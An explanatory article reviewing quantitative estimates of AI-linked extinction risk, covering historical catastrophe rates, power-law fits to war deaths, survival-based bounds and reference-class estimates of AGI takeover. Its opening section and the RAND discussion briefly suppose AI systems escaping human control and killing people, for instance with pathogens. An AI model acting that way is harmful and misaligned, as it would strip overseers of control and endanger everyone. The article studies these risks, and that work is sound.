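# Could AI turn pandemics, war and famine into extinction? What the quantitative studies show

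## What these studies try to measure

One way to estimate the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) starts with the historical record of mass deaths from epidemics, wars and famines. Researchers count how often such events have happened, judge how much AI could raise their frequency or death tolls, and then estimate how likely one of them would be to kill everyone. The result is a probability of human extinction over some period, often to the end of this century.

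In this approach, AI makes existing dangers worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's term "risk factor" for something that may not threaten humanity's future directly but makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push them to develop or use weapons of mass destruction. The paper describes several ways AI could act as a risk factor. False information on social media could undermine quarantine and vaccination in a pandemic, AI tools could help a malicious group design a pathogen, and an AI arms race between nuclear states could raise the chance of a first strike. Some of these effects could make disasters more frequent, and others could make them more severe. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*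 (2022) makes the same distinction for war, where new weapons could make conflicts deadlier and AI that threatens a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack could make them more likely.

AI could also be a new cause of death in its own right. In their literature review, *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) say that the scenario most directly linked to extinction is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. There is no series of past events of this kind to count, so an estimate based on past plagues and wars leaves this danger out, and a low result covers only part of the risk. The two kinds of risk can overlap, since an AI system beyond human control might use a pathogen as a weapon. There would then be historical data on pathogens but none on attacks by such a system.

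### Outcomes that are easy to confuse

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a stated share of humanity, usually 1% or 10%. With about eight billion people alive, those thresholds are roughly 80 million and 800 million deaths, so an estimate for one can't be used for the other. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, an essay that extrapolates from past disasters, uses a 1% fall in population as its threshold when it models how rates vary with severity.

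Extinction means the death of every human being, which is far more extreme than a catastrophe that kills 10% of people. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. He estimates that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

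The wider term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints: biological extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which recovery is impossible, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A disaster could kill billions without reaching any of these endpoints. The third could happen without a disaster, to a population that remained large, healthy and prosperous.

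Structural unemployment is lasting joblessness that occurs because the economy no longer demands the work people can do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how AI might cause it by displacing workers faster than new industries can absorb them, and how wages might fall below the cost of subsistence. That would be a grave harm, but unemployment does not directly kill people, so any estimate of its contribution to extinction risk has to explain how it would lead to extinction. Health researchers can compare fatal and non-fatal harms using the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability, but DALYs do not measure the probability of extinction.

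Published figures often combine these outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers don't show how much of that probability is for extinction alone. The popular term p(doom), a person's best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, is even less precise. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use it to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The specialist literature also mixes outcomes. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) collected 67 quantified claims about existential hazards and found that some concerned extinction, some a global catastrophe or a collapse,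 and some no definite level of severity.

### The general form of the estimate

For each hazard the estimate needs three inputs. The base rate, r, is how often that kind of event has happened, here per year. The amplification factor, m, is the number by which AI multiplies it. The share q is the fraction of such events that would kill everyone. Multiplied together they give a yearly rate of extinction events from that hazard. If events arrive at random, independently and at a steady rate, the chance of getting through T years without a single fatal one is exp(−T × r × m × q). Adding the hazards together and subtracting from one gives the probability of extinction:

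P = 1 − exp(−T × Σ rᵢmᵢqᵢ)

where the sum runs over all hazards i.

Sienicki and Sienicki use a simpler version of the same split, multiplying the probability of an AI-mediated catastrophe by the probability that it then leads to an existential outcome. They assign no numbers to these probabilities. They also add a second term, which the formula above lacks, for existential outcomes that occur without any such catastrophe, and they warn against dropping it unless one is prepared to say that its probability is zero.

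As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a certain kind of catastrophe has a base rate of 0.002 a year, or one in 500 years, that AI makes it five times as frequent, and that one such event in a thousand would kill everyone. Over 75 years, the probability of extinction is then about 75 × 0.002 × 5 × 0.001 = 0.00075, or 0.075%. Without AI's effect, it would be 0.015%, so AI adds 0.06 percentage points.

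Now keep the base rate and the period and change the other two inputs. These values are invented as well.

| | q = 0.00001 | q = 0.001 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 0.0003% | 0.03% | 3% |
| m = 5 | 0.00075% | 0.075% | 7.2% |
| m = 50 | 0.0075% | 0.75% | 53% |

The figures in the corners of the table differ by a factor of more than 170,000, but halving or doubling the base rate, r, moves the central figure only between about 0.04% and 0.15%. As long as the result is small, a tenfold error in r changes it as much as a tenfold error in m or q. However, past events at least constrain r. There is no long record of a world with advanced AI from which to measure m, and there are no observed cases from which to measure q, because no event has ever killed everyone.

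Real estimates can also differ this widely. Beard and colleagues report a dispute over laboratory research that makes influenza viruses more dangerous. Two groups of researchers estimated the risk of a resulting pandemic by multiplying the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that biosecurity then fails. Although both groups used this same simple model, their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

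The formula also makes three simplifying assumptions. It treats m as constant, though AI systems in 2030 and 2090 are unlikely to warrant the same multiplier. It treats hazards as separate, so it doesn't easily account for a war that sets off a famine and an epidemic. And it applies one q to all events of a kind, although the extra events that AI causes may be deadlier than the historical ones (an engineered virus might not resemble influenza, for example). If AI also weakens the response to disasters, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen fear, it raises q as well as m, though it could instead lower both. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen grant that AI might help people deal with existential risks, but they don't try to work out the net effect, and they call quantifying their own causal diagram "both challenging and speculative".

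Uplift resembles m but is a different quantity. It is how much more a person can accomplish with AI help than without it. If an experiment found that AI doubles the share of novices who complete a laboratory task, it would not follow that pandemics become twice as frequent. That also depends on how many people would try to cause one, what other obstacles they face, and how many outbreaks have other causes.

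### Three kinds of study

The most direct way to estimate the base rate is to extrapolate from historical records. At its simplest, this means counting events, dividing by the number of years and assuming that the rate will stay the same. For events larger than any on record, researchers must also make an assumption about the severity tail, the part of a statistical distribution that describes the rarest and deadliest cases. Beard and colleagues cite Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who fitted a power law to deaths from biological warfare and terrorism, and Bagus, who used an exponential distribution for influenza pandemics. In a power law, the tail exponent sets how fast probability falls as death tolls rise. With an exponent of 0.5, an event ten times as deadly is about a third as likely. If AI made every event ten times as deadly without changing how often events occur, the same exponent implies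 that events above any given size in the tail would become about three times as frequent. Probability falls much faster in an exponential tail, so the choice of curve can determine the result regardless of what is assumed about AI.

Such work can establish roughly how often events of a size already seen have occurred. Estimates for larger events depend on extending the curve beyond the data. In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute of his reply to Beard and colleagues, Seth Baum points out that past event data cannot quantify the most severe catastrophes because they have never happened. There is also a selection effect, since nobody would be here to record a past event that had wiped out humanity, however probable it once was.

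Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that extinction from AI has no usable reference class, meaning no set of similar past events from which to take a rate. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) had tried several, including other alleged extinction threats such as asteroids and bioterrorism. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such classes bear on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. This is a strong objection to a base rate for AI as a new cause. It has less force against a base rate for pandemics, which do have a reference class, but there the amplification factor is difficult to estimate.

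Researchers fill the gap with elicited forecasts, in which they ask people for the probability of extinction as a whole or of a single input. They might ask for the yearly chance of a large pandemic with and without some AI capability, and take the ratio of the two answers as m. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, as the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of this kind at the time they wrote. AI experts there gave a median probability of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on settled questions, gave a median of 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds after months of debate with money at stake.

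A forecast of this kind is good evidence of what informed people believe and how much they disagree, but it does not establish whether they are right. A track record helps less with that than one would hope. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a number below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. Someone who overrates very rare events can therefore look as skilled as someone who does not.

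A single probability also doesn't show how much the expert who gave it knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but the true chance could be anything from one in six to four in six. For AI risk, Lohn suggests asking experts for three figures that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it will not, and their ignorance. A stated probability of 25% could then mean 0.25, 0.75 and no ignorance, or it could mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. An expert who gives the second set is saying that hardly any evidence exists, and that the little there is runs three to one against a catastrophe.

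An analysis of physical feasibility examines whether a scenario could kill everyone, without estimating how likely it is. Vermeer's team at RAND started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it using nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They considered only whether an AI system could succeed, not whether it would try. This method can rule out a mechanism, which means setting q in the formula at or near zero for that hazard, or it can show that no known physical limit stands in the way. It cannot provide a probability, because a scenario with a one in ten chance and a scenario with a one in a billion chance both count as possible.

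The team concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to kill everyone, and that AI would need, among other things, control of key physical systems and the ability to keep operating without human support. The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that killing off a population is easy for anyone who already controls it, even with low technology, and that an AI system in that position would not need to hurry. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely people are to lose control in the first place, which a study of warheads, pathogens and greenhouse gases could not settle.

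## How often past events have killed a large share of humanity

For *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, merged five Wikipedia lists of major wars, slavery and other forced labour, famines, epidemics, and natural disasters. He divided each death toll by the world population at the start of the event. He left out technological disasters, whose death tolls were much smaller, and genocides, because many took place during wars and their victims were already in the war totals.

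Steinhardt counts an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 0.1% of humanity. There are 85 of these: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. (The Taiping Rebellion appears twice, as a war and as a famine.) A strict catastrophe must have killed at least 1% of humanity and lasted less than a decade. Seventeen events qualify, and Steinhardt, in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the essay, lists them all:

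| Event | Years | Share of humanity killed | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | 27.2% | Epidemic |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–549 | 14.9% | Epidemic |
| An Lushan Rebellion, China | 755–763 | 4.6% | War |
| World War II | 1939–1945 | 3.1% | War |
| Spanish flu | 1918–1920 | 2.2% | Epidemic |
| Cocoliztli epidemic, Mexico | 1545–1548 | 1.7% | Epidemic |
| Great Famine, Europe | 1315–1317 | 1.7% | Famine |
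| Deccan famine, India | 1630–1632 | 1.4% | Famine |
| Chinese famine | 1333–1337 | 1.3% | Famine |
| Famines in east-central China | 1907–1911 | 1.3% | Famine |
| Smallpox epidemic, Mexico | 1519–1520 | 1.3% | Epidemic |
| Great Bengal famine | 1769–1773 | 1.2% | Famine |
| Famine in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere | 1876–1879 | 1.2% | Famine |
| Chalisa famine, India | 1783–1784 | 1.2% | Famine |
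| Doji bara famine, India | 1789–1793 | 1.2% | Famine |
| World War I | 1914–1918 | 1.1% | War |
| Qin's wars of unification, China | 230–221 BCE | 1.0% | War |

The table lists four wars and five epidemics, while the essay's text lists five wars and four epidemics, but the total is the same. Eleven of the events began after 1500. That is 0.021 a year over the 523 years to 2023, so Steinhardt's rate of 2% a year for events that kill 1% of humanity is correct. Under the looser definition, he counts 51 events since 1500 and gives a rate of 0.11 a year, but 51 events over 523 years is closer to 0.10.

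Steinhardt's rate of 0.2% a year for events that kill 10% of humanity has a weaker basis. Only the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian were that deadly, and both came before 1500. He extrapolated the rate from the one for 1% events, assuming that events ten times as deadly are a tenth as frequent (a tail exponent of 1). A direct count gives two events in about 2,020 years, or 0.1% a year, half his figure. Both events were epidemics, and no war or famine in the data killed a tenth of humanity within ten years.

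The ten-year limit also affects the count. In an older version of the table, the Mongol invasions killed 9.3% of humanity, but over two centuries, and the fall of China's Ming dynasty killed 4.7% over 65 years. Removing the limit would add at least five events since 1500 to the eleven. The Great Chinese Famine of 1959–1961 was short enough to qualify, but its 29 million deaths were just under 1% of the world's population.

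### The rates over 75 years

Multiplying a yearly rate of 0.02 by 75 years gives 1.5, which is the expected number of events. The chance of at least one event, if events are independent and the rate is steady, is 1 − exp(−1.5), or 78%. The same calculation for other thresholds and periods gives:

| Share killed | Source of the rate | Yearly rate | Chance of at least one in 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
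| 1% | Count since 1500 | 2% | 78% |
| 1% | Count since the year 1 | 0.8% | 45% |
| 10% | Steinhardt's curve | 0.2% | 14% |
| 10% | Count since the year 1 | 0.1% | 7% |

Chance alone makes these figures very uncertain. The usual 95% interval for the rate gives a range of 54% to 94% for the first probability, which is based on eleven events, and about 1% to 24% for the last, which is based on only two.

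### Gaps in the record

Steinhardt thinks reporting bias is very likely. The recorded rate of catastrophes rises in the 1500s and again in the 1900s for every type of event, including famines, which better technology should have made rarer. More likely, people recorded more of the later disasters, or more of those records survive.

The table lists five strict catastrophes in the first fifteen centuries CE and eleven in the slightly more than five centuries since, so the first jump is a roughly sixfold rise in the yearly rate. It lists none between 763 and 1315. If the true rate had been 2% a year throughout, the chance of such a long gap would be about one in 60,000. Either these events were much rarer in the Middle Ages or the lists are missing some.

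Starting the count in 1500 reduces this problem, which is the main reason to prefer 2% to the lower rate for the whole period. The bias probably matters less for the very largest events, because a plague that killed a quarter of humanity would have left traces in many places, while a famine that killed 1% may have struck a single region that left few documents. Fast events that killed 0.1% of humanity appear in the data about 0.08 times a year, but Steinhardt's curve predicts 0.2. He suggests that smaller disasters may be under-reported, or that the curve has the wrong shape.

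Death tolls are uncertain even for famous events. *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe* (What We Owe the Future, 2023), which reviews the evidence on the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu, describes existing work as scattered across sources of varying reliability. Steinhardt warns that many historical estimates involve guesswork. If the Plague of Justinian killed 25 million people instead of the 39 million in his table, the number of events above the 10% threshold drops from two to one.

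It is also hard to tell whether the rate has changed. Steinhardt suspects that a peak between 1850 and 1950 is an artefact of better records. His two statistical tests on the decades from 1500 to 1900 showed no significant departure from a constant rate, but with so few events per decade they could easily have missed one. These events have been rarer since about 1950. The first half of the twentieth century had nine famines and five major wars above the 0.1% threshold, while the second half had one of each. Epidemics fell only from two to one, and COVID-19 followed in 2019.

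Steinhardt credits better food production and storage for the decline in famines, and hopes the decline will last. He attributes the decline in wars to American dominance, which he thinks may be ending. There has been no strict catastrophe since 1945, but if the chance of one were 2% a year, there would be about a one in five chance of going eighty years without one. The gap since 1945 is therefore only weak evidence that the rate has fallen.

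Steinhardt leaves open whether the rate of disasters should be measured in calendar years. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the nineteen centuries before. If disasters kept pace with economic growth, there should be far more of them per decade now than in the past, but he does not see this in his data.

### Disasters with several causes

Many of the worst events had more than one cause. According to the leading theory of the Black Death, a changing climate in Asia drove rodents towards populated areas, and a cooling climate in Europe caused famines that left people more vulnerable to disease. The Taiping Rebellion grew out of unrest over famine, and many of the deaths were then caused by drought, hunger and disease. Disease rather than war caused most of the deaths in the European colonisation of the Americas. Steinhardt concludes that anyone who wants fewer or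 milder catastrophes should also work on their earlier causes.

This matters because AI could affect several of these causes at once. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a disaster happens only when an epidemic strikes during a famine and a war blocks relief. If AI made each of those conditions 50% more likely, and they were independent, the combination would become 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = about 3.4 times as likely. An estimate that looked at each hazard separately would miss most of that increase. If AI instead made each condition 20% less likely, for example by improving harvests and medicine, the combination would become about half as likely.

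It is less clear how often real disasters work this way. Steinhardt gives examples but does not compare the number of causes behind large and small events. Historians have also had more reason to look for every cause of the Black Death than of a little-known local epidemic.

### What Steinhardt expects from AI

Steinhardt argues that the existence of a new technology can't by itself justify a rate of catastrophe far above the historical one, since people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe by his definition. He therefore looks for technologies that resemble past causes of mass death, such as pathogens, which copy themselves and adapt, and armies and states, which coordinate large numbers of people. He thinks AI resembles both, because AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly to new data and learn to coordinate in very large groups. He adds that AI could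 cause political unrest by putting people out of work and could speed up the creation of engineered pathogens, though he grants that counting those dangers under AI may count them twice.

Steinhardt also gives reasons for a lower estimate. AI-assisted research could help with famines and climate change, and greater prosperity could reduce unrest. The historical rate implies about a 5% chance over 25 years of an event that kills 10% of humanity, and on balance he expects AI to add another 10 percentage points.

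That triples the risk, an apparent amplification factor of about three, but it is his personal judgement and he did not calculate it from the disaster data. It also covers disasters that AI causes directly as well as those it makes worse, so multiplying the rates for wars and epidemics by three and then adding a separate risk from AI would count the directly caused disasters twice.

### The bound from human survival

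The disaster lists contain no extinctions, but how long humans have survived limits how high the natural risk can be. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) assumes a constant yearly rate of extinction from natural causes, μ, so the probability of surviving t years is exp(−μt). When t is the time humans have survived, this expression gives the likelihood of μ, which is how probable that survival would have been at a given rate. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of one in 10,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been exp(−20), or about one in 500 million.

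To turn this into a bound, they chose a likelihood low enough to rule a rate out and solved for μ. For a likelihood of one in a million, μ = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 = 0.000069, or roughly one in 14,000 a year. A less strict cut-off or a longer record gives a lower bound:

| Record of survival | Bound at a likelihood of 1 in 10 | Bound at a likelihood of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
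| *Homo sapiens* with older Moroccan fossils, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The highest of these bounds implies a risk of natural extinction of at most 0.5% over 75 years, and the lowest implies at most 0.009%. The true risk could be far below either. A likelihood of one in ten does not mean there is a 10% chance that the rate is that high, because calculating that chance would require a judgement about how plausible different rates were to begin with.

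Other evidence is consistent with the bound. Estimates from fossils put the typical extinction rate of mammal species at no more than about two per million years, and *Homo erectus* survived for over 1.7 million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for survivorship bias and found little effect in the models they considered plausible. Steinhardt lists the Toba eruption, some 74,000 years ago, as a possible cause of a 97% fall in the human population, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call the theory controversial and cite evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

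The bound also gives a reason not to estimate the extinction rate by extending Steinhardt's curve for smaller disasters. If the curve held for events that kill everyone, they would occur at a rate of 0.02% a year, or one in 5,000. At that rate, humans would have had almost no chance of lasting 200,000 years. The comparison is imperfect, since Steinhardt's data include wars and come from a far more connected world than that of early humans.

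The bound's main limitation is that it covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, so it does not apply to nuclear war or AI. It can still help test claims that modern conditions have made a natural hazard worse. For example, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease above one in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14 on the most cautious bound, or 870 on the lowest. The same test applies to claims about AI and natural pandemics, but not to claims about engineered pathogens.

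### Reference classes for AI

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for a starting probability for AI itself, specifically for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans. He collected several classes of events to which its arrival might belong and worked out how often each had led to extinction. He also estimated takeover, by which he means the share of resources otherwise available to humans that AI would come to control. His weighted averages for the first fifty years are:

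| Reference class | Extinction | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a newly capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| Product defects | 2.3% | none given |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | 0.005% | none given |
| Governments and corporations | none given | 20% |
| All classes | 3.75% | 15.7% |

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the arrival of a newly capable species. The starting probability this gives depends almost entirely on which animals count as similar to a superhuman AI. About half of the species of very large animals died out after humans reached their habitats, so if humans are the only comparable case, the probability is around 50%. But other great apes are also intelligent and, as far as he knows, none of them has driven another species to extinction. Dividing by the eight species of great ape lowers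 the figure to 6%, and dividing by about 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.1%.

Freitas-Groff listed past inventions that an observer might reasonably have feared would end humanity. Because none did, the estimated risk from the next one depends on what one assumes before looking at the record. He used a standard statistical starting assumption (the Jeffreys prior), under which the next invention has a 1/(2n + 2) probability of ending humanity after n have not. For nine categories of invention, that is 5%. Another common assumption, that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, would give 9%. He suggests treating his result as an upper limit because it ignores humanity's long survival.

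The extinction estimate also depends heavily on how Freitas-Groff combines the classes. The ordinary weighted average is 3.75%, but the weighted geometric mean, which is less affected by a few high figures, is about 0.03%. Some of his summary figures also contain errors. For example, the 30.5% in the table is lower than the smallest estimate he reports for that class, 34.3%. He describes the work as rough and encourages readers to adjust the results. His overall range for extinction by 2070 is one in 10,000 to one in six.

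For takeover, the estimates range from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. They are higher than the extinction estimates partly because they measure something different. The 4% for extinction is the probability of an event that either happens or doesn't, while takeover is mostly a matter of degree, so 20% means control of a fifth of the resources, as when a government spends a fifth of national income. People could still be alive and well, and Freitas-Groff notes that takeover in his sense could even increase human potential.

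The choice of classes also widens the gap between the takeover and extinction figures. The class of newly capable species provides both measures, and their averages are almost equal. The takeover figure is higher overall partly because it includes governments and corporations, which control a great deal but have never caused an extinction. The extinction figure includes asteroids and other threats with tiny probabilities. Freitas-Groff expects the risk of existential catastrophe to lie between the two figures.

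## Extrapolating from past wars to a war that kills everyone

Any estimate of the chance that a war kills everyone has to extend a curve far beyond the wars on record, and the usual choice is a power law. If x_min is the size at which the power law begins to hold, the probability that an event of at least that size reaches size x is

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^(−a)

where a is the tail exponent. Suppose x_min is 0.1% of humanity, or about eight million people today. Extinction is a thousand times larger, and its probability depends heavily on a:

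| Tail exponent a | Chance of reaching 1% | Chance of reaching 10% | Chance of reaching 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.003% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of ten for a war that kills 1% of humanity, which has happened a few times, and by a factor of a thousand for a war that kills everyone, which has never happened.

### Power laws fitted to past wars

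Most of this research uses data from the Correlates of War project, which lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war caused 7,900 battle deaths and the Second World War caused 16.6 million, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025). *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07 to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, and found the fit statistically plausible. Papers on war usually give the exponent of the probability density, which is a + 1, so a is about 0.53 here.

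Other fits are similar. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) cites density exponents for whole wars from three researchers, ranging from about 1.5 to 1.7. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) found exponents of 1.54 to 1.64 in three datasets. These correspond to values of *a* between 0.5 and 0.7, near the top row of the table.

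The political scientist Bear Braumoeller used a curve of this kind in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). He estimated that any given war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing 8 billion battle deaths. A curve with an exponent of 0.53 and a threshold of 7,061 deaths gives similar chances, 1 in 165 and 3.3 in 10,000. At the historical rate of about one interstate war every two years, 75 years would bring 37 or 38 wars. Using Braumoeller's estimates, the chance that at least one of them would be twice as deadly as the Second World War is about 17%, and the chance that at least one would cause 8 billion battle deaths is about 1.1%.

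Stephen Clare, a researcher on conflict between great powers, started from Braumoeller's work but gave some weight to the possibility that wars have become rarer and less likely to escalate since 1945. He estimated a 0.95% chance of an extinction-level war between 2023 and 2099, or 0.0124% a year.

Even if the power law is right, these figures are sensitive to small changes in its exponent. Moving the exponent by 0.07 in either direction changes the chance of 8 billion battle deaths from 3.3 in 10,000 to as little as 1.3 or as much as 8.8. Battle deaths also leave out most civilians, because total excess deaths from war are extremely hard to measure (Mogensen 2021, *Is War Declining?*). If one civilian died for every soldier, 4 billion battle deaths would be enough for extinction, and the probability would rise by a little over 40%.

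A bigger problem is that a curve can fit past events well and still fail further out. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* also found a density exponent of 1.51 for earthquakes. If that pattern held at every scale, about one in 300 earthquakes that kill at least 100,000 people would kill everyone. No earthquake could do that, because the shaking is local. Wars can spread in a way that earthquakes can't, but whether they can spread to everyone depends on armies and weapons, which the exponent doesn't measure. Curves with thinner tails, such as the log-normal, fit the war data about as well as the power law does.

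### Correcting for the size of the population

A power law with an exponent below 1 has no finite average, because the rare giant events are so large that the average keeps growing as more data come in. For wars this is impossible, since a war cannot kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, corrected for this using 565 conflicts from the year 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They first scaled every death toll to a world population of 7.2 billion, then applied a transformation:

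Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

Here Y is the scaled death toll, H is the world population and L is the lowest toll in the fit, 145,000. The transformation hardly changes the death tolls of ordinary wars. The toll of the Second World War, in today's terms, rises from 228 million to 231 million. The toll of a war that killed half of humanity rises from 3.6 billion to 5 billion. For a war that killed 99% of people, the transformed toll is 33 billion, and for one that killed everyone it is infinite.

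Because Z has no upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb could fit it with a generalised Pareto distribution (a family of curves that includes the power law) and then convert the result back to real deaths. The fit has a tail exponent of about 0.63 and implies that conflicts above the threshold kill an average of 37 million people in today's terms, about twice the average in the data. They think the historical average is too low because the record is too short to contain the worst wars the curve allows.

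The correction lowers the risk of extinction less than one might expect. Formally, the probability that everyone dies is now zero, because that outcome corresponds to an infinite Z. But under the fitted parameters, a conflict above the threshold still has a 0.07% chance of killing at least 99% of humanity, compared with a 0.18% chance of killing everyone if the limit is ignored. These two probabilities follow from Cirillo and Taleb's fit, though their paper does not report them. It does report that conflicts with at least 500,000 deaths in today's terms occurred every 9.6 years on average. Together, these figures imply a yearly chance of about 0.012% that a conflict kills 99% of humanity, which would leave about 80 million survivors at today's population.

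Cirillo and Taleb also checked whether bad data could explain the heavy tail. They drew 100,000 random resamples of their conflicts, and fewer than 0.5% gave an exponent of 1 or more. This is good evidence that the tail is heavy within the historical record. But the deadliest conflict in that record, China's Three Kingdoms period, killed 19% of humanity over several decades, so any estimate for a war that kills a larger share is an extrapolation.

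### Grilo's much lower estimates

In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo (2024) argues that the far tail is much thinner than a power law fitted to many wars would suggest. He had already tried to show this with Correlates of War figures for combatants killed in each year from 1816 to 2014. He took the deadliest 10% of years, about 20 in all, and fitted all 111 types of distribution in the scientific software library SciPy. He assumed that combatants make up half of all war deaths. The median yearly probability of extinction across the 100 best fits was 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about one in 16 trillion, which Grilo calls astronomically low.

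The average across the same 100 fits was 0.132% a year, about 20 billion times the median. The ordinary power law alone gave 0.0122%, almost exactly Clare's figure. Grilo and Clare therefore disagreed because Grilo considered many other curves and took the median, not because their data differed.

For his 2024 study, Grilo switched to the Conflict Catalog, Peter Brecke's dataset covering 1400 to 2000, which includes civilian deaths. The dataset misses many early conflicts, so Grilo asked Brecke what share of deaths it included. Brecke guessed 3% to 5% for 1400, rising to nearly all in the twentieth century, but warned that this was little better than a wild guess. Grilo scaled up each year's deaths accordingly. In the adjusted data, war killed just under 1% of humanity in the deadliest year.

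Estimates from the 111 distributions again varied widely, with a median annual probability of extinction of zero and a 95th percentile of about 5%. Grilo rejects the high figure because, at that rate, humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. The generalised Pareto distribution, which is recommended in statistical theory for modelling tails, gave exactly zero in the first study and 0.035% a year in the second. The second estimate is nearly three times Clare's, though Grilo considers the distribution a poor fit.

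Because of this variation, Grilo gives more weight to a simpler method. He fitted power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the deadliest years:

| Years included in the fit | Yearly probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| Deadliest 48% | about 0.012% |
| Years that killed at least 0.1% of humanity | about 0.001% |
| Deadliest 33 years | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Deadliest 32 years | 9.0 × 10⁻¹² |

The probability falls sharply because years in which more than about 0.1% of humanity is killed become rare much faster than expected from the rest of the data. The last row implies a tail exponent of about 4, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for the fits to whole wars. Grilo argues that the far tail is the part that matters for extinction, and that it ought to bend downwards because deaths cannot exceed the population. He thinks 32 years are enough for a reliable fit.

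That last claim is doubtful. Using 32 years instead of 33 lowers the result by a factor of 19. The 32 years are also unlikely to be independent evidence. The deadliest years in the adjusted data fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, which Grilo attributes to the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648). If most of the 32 points come from that one war, the steep curve may mainly reflect how evenly its deaths were spread over the years, and would then be weak evidence of how large a different war could become. Brecke's guesses also affect the result, since Grilo's adjustment multiplies the recorded deaths of those years by 11 or 12. Without the adjustment, the deadliest years are those of the two world wars.

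Aaron Clauset, who has published several power-law studies of war, gave Grilo another reason for caution after the first study. Chance affects the largest events most, so data from a true power law will often appear to bend downwards at the end. Grilo replied that noisy data should make us rely more on what we already know, which is that the tail cannot continue past the world population. He is right that the tail has to end, but his curve starts to bend at about 0.1% of the world population, which is too early for that limit alone to explain.

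### Deaths per war or deaths per year

Braumoeller and Clauset count total deaths per war, while Grilo counts the share of humanity killed each year. Grilo does this because people are also born during wars, so a war that killed eight billion people over a century would not necessarily end the species. The world population grew by nearly 5% between 1939 and 1945, despite the Second World War.

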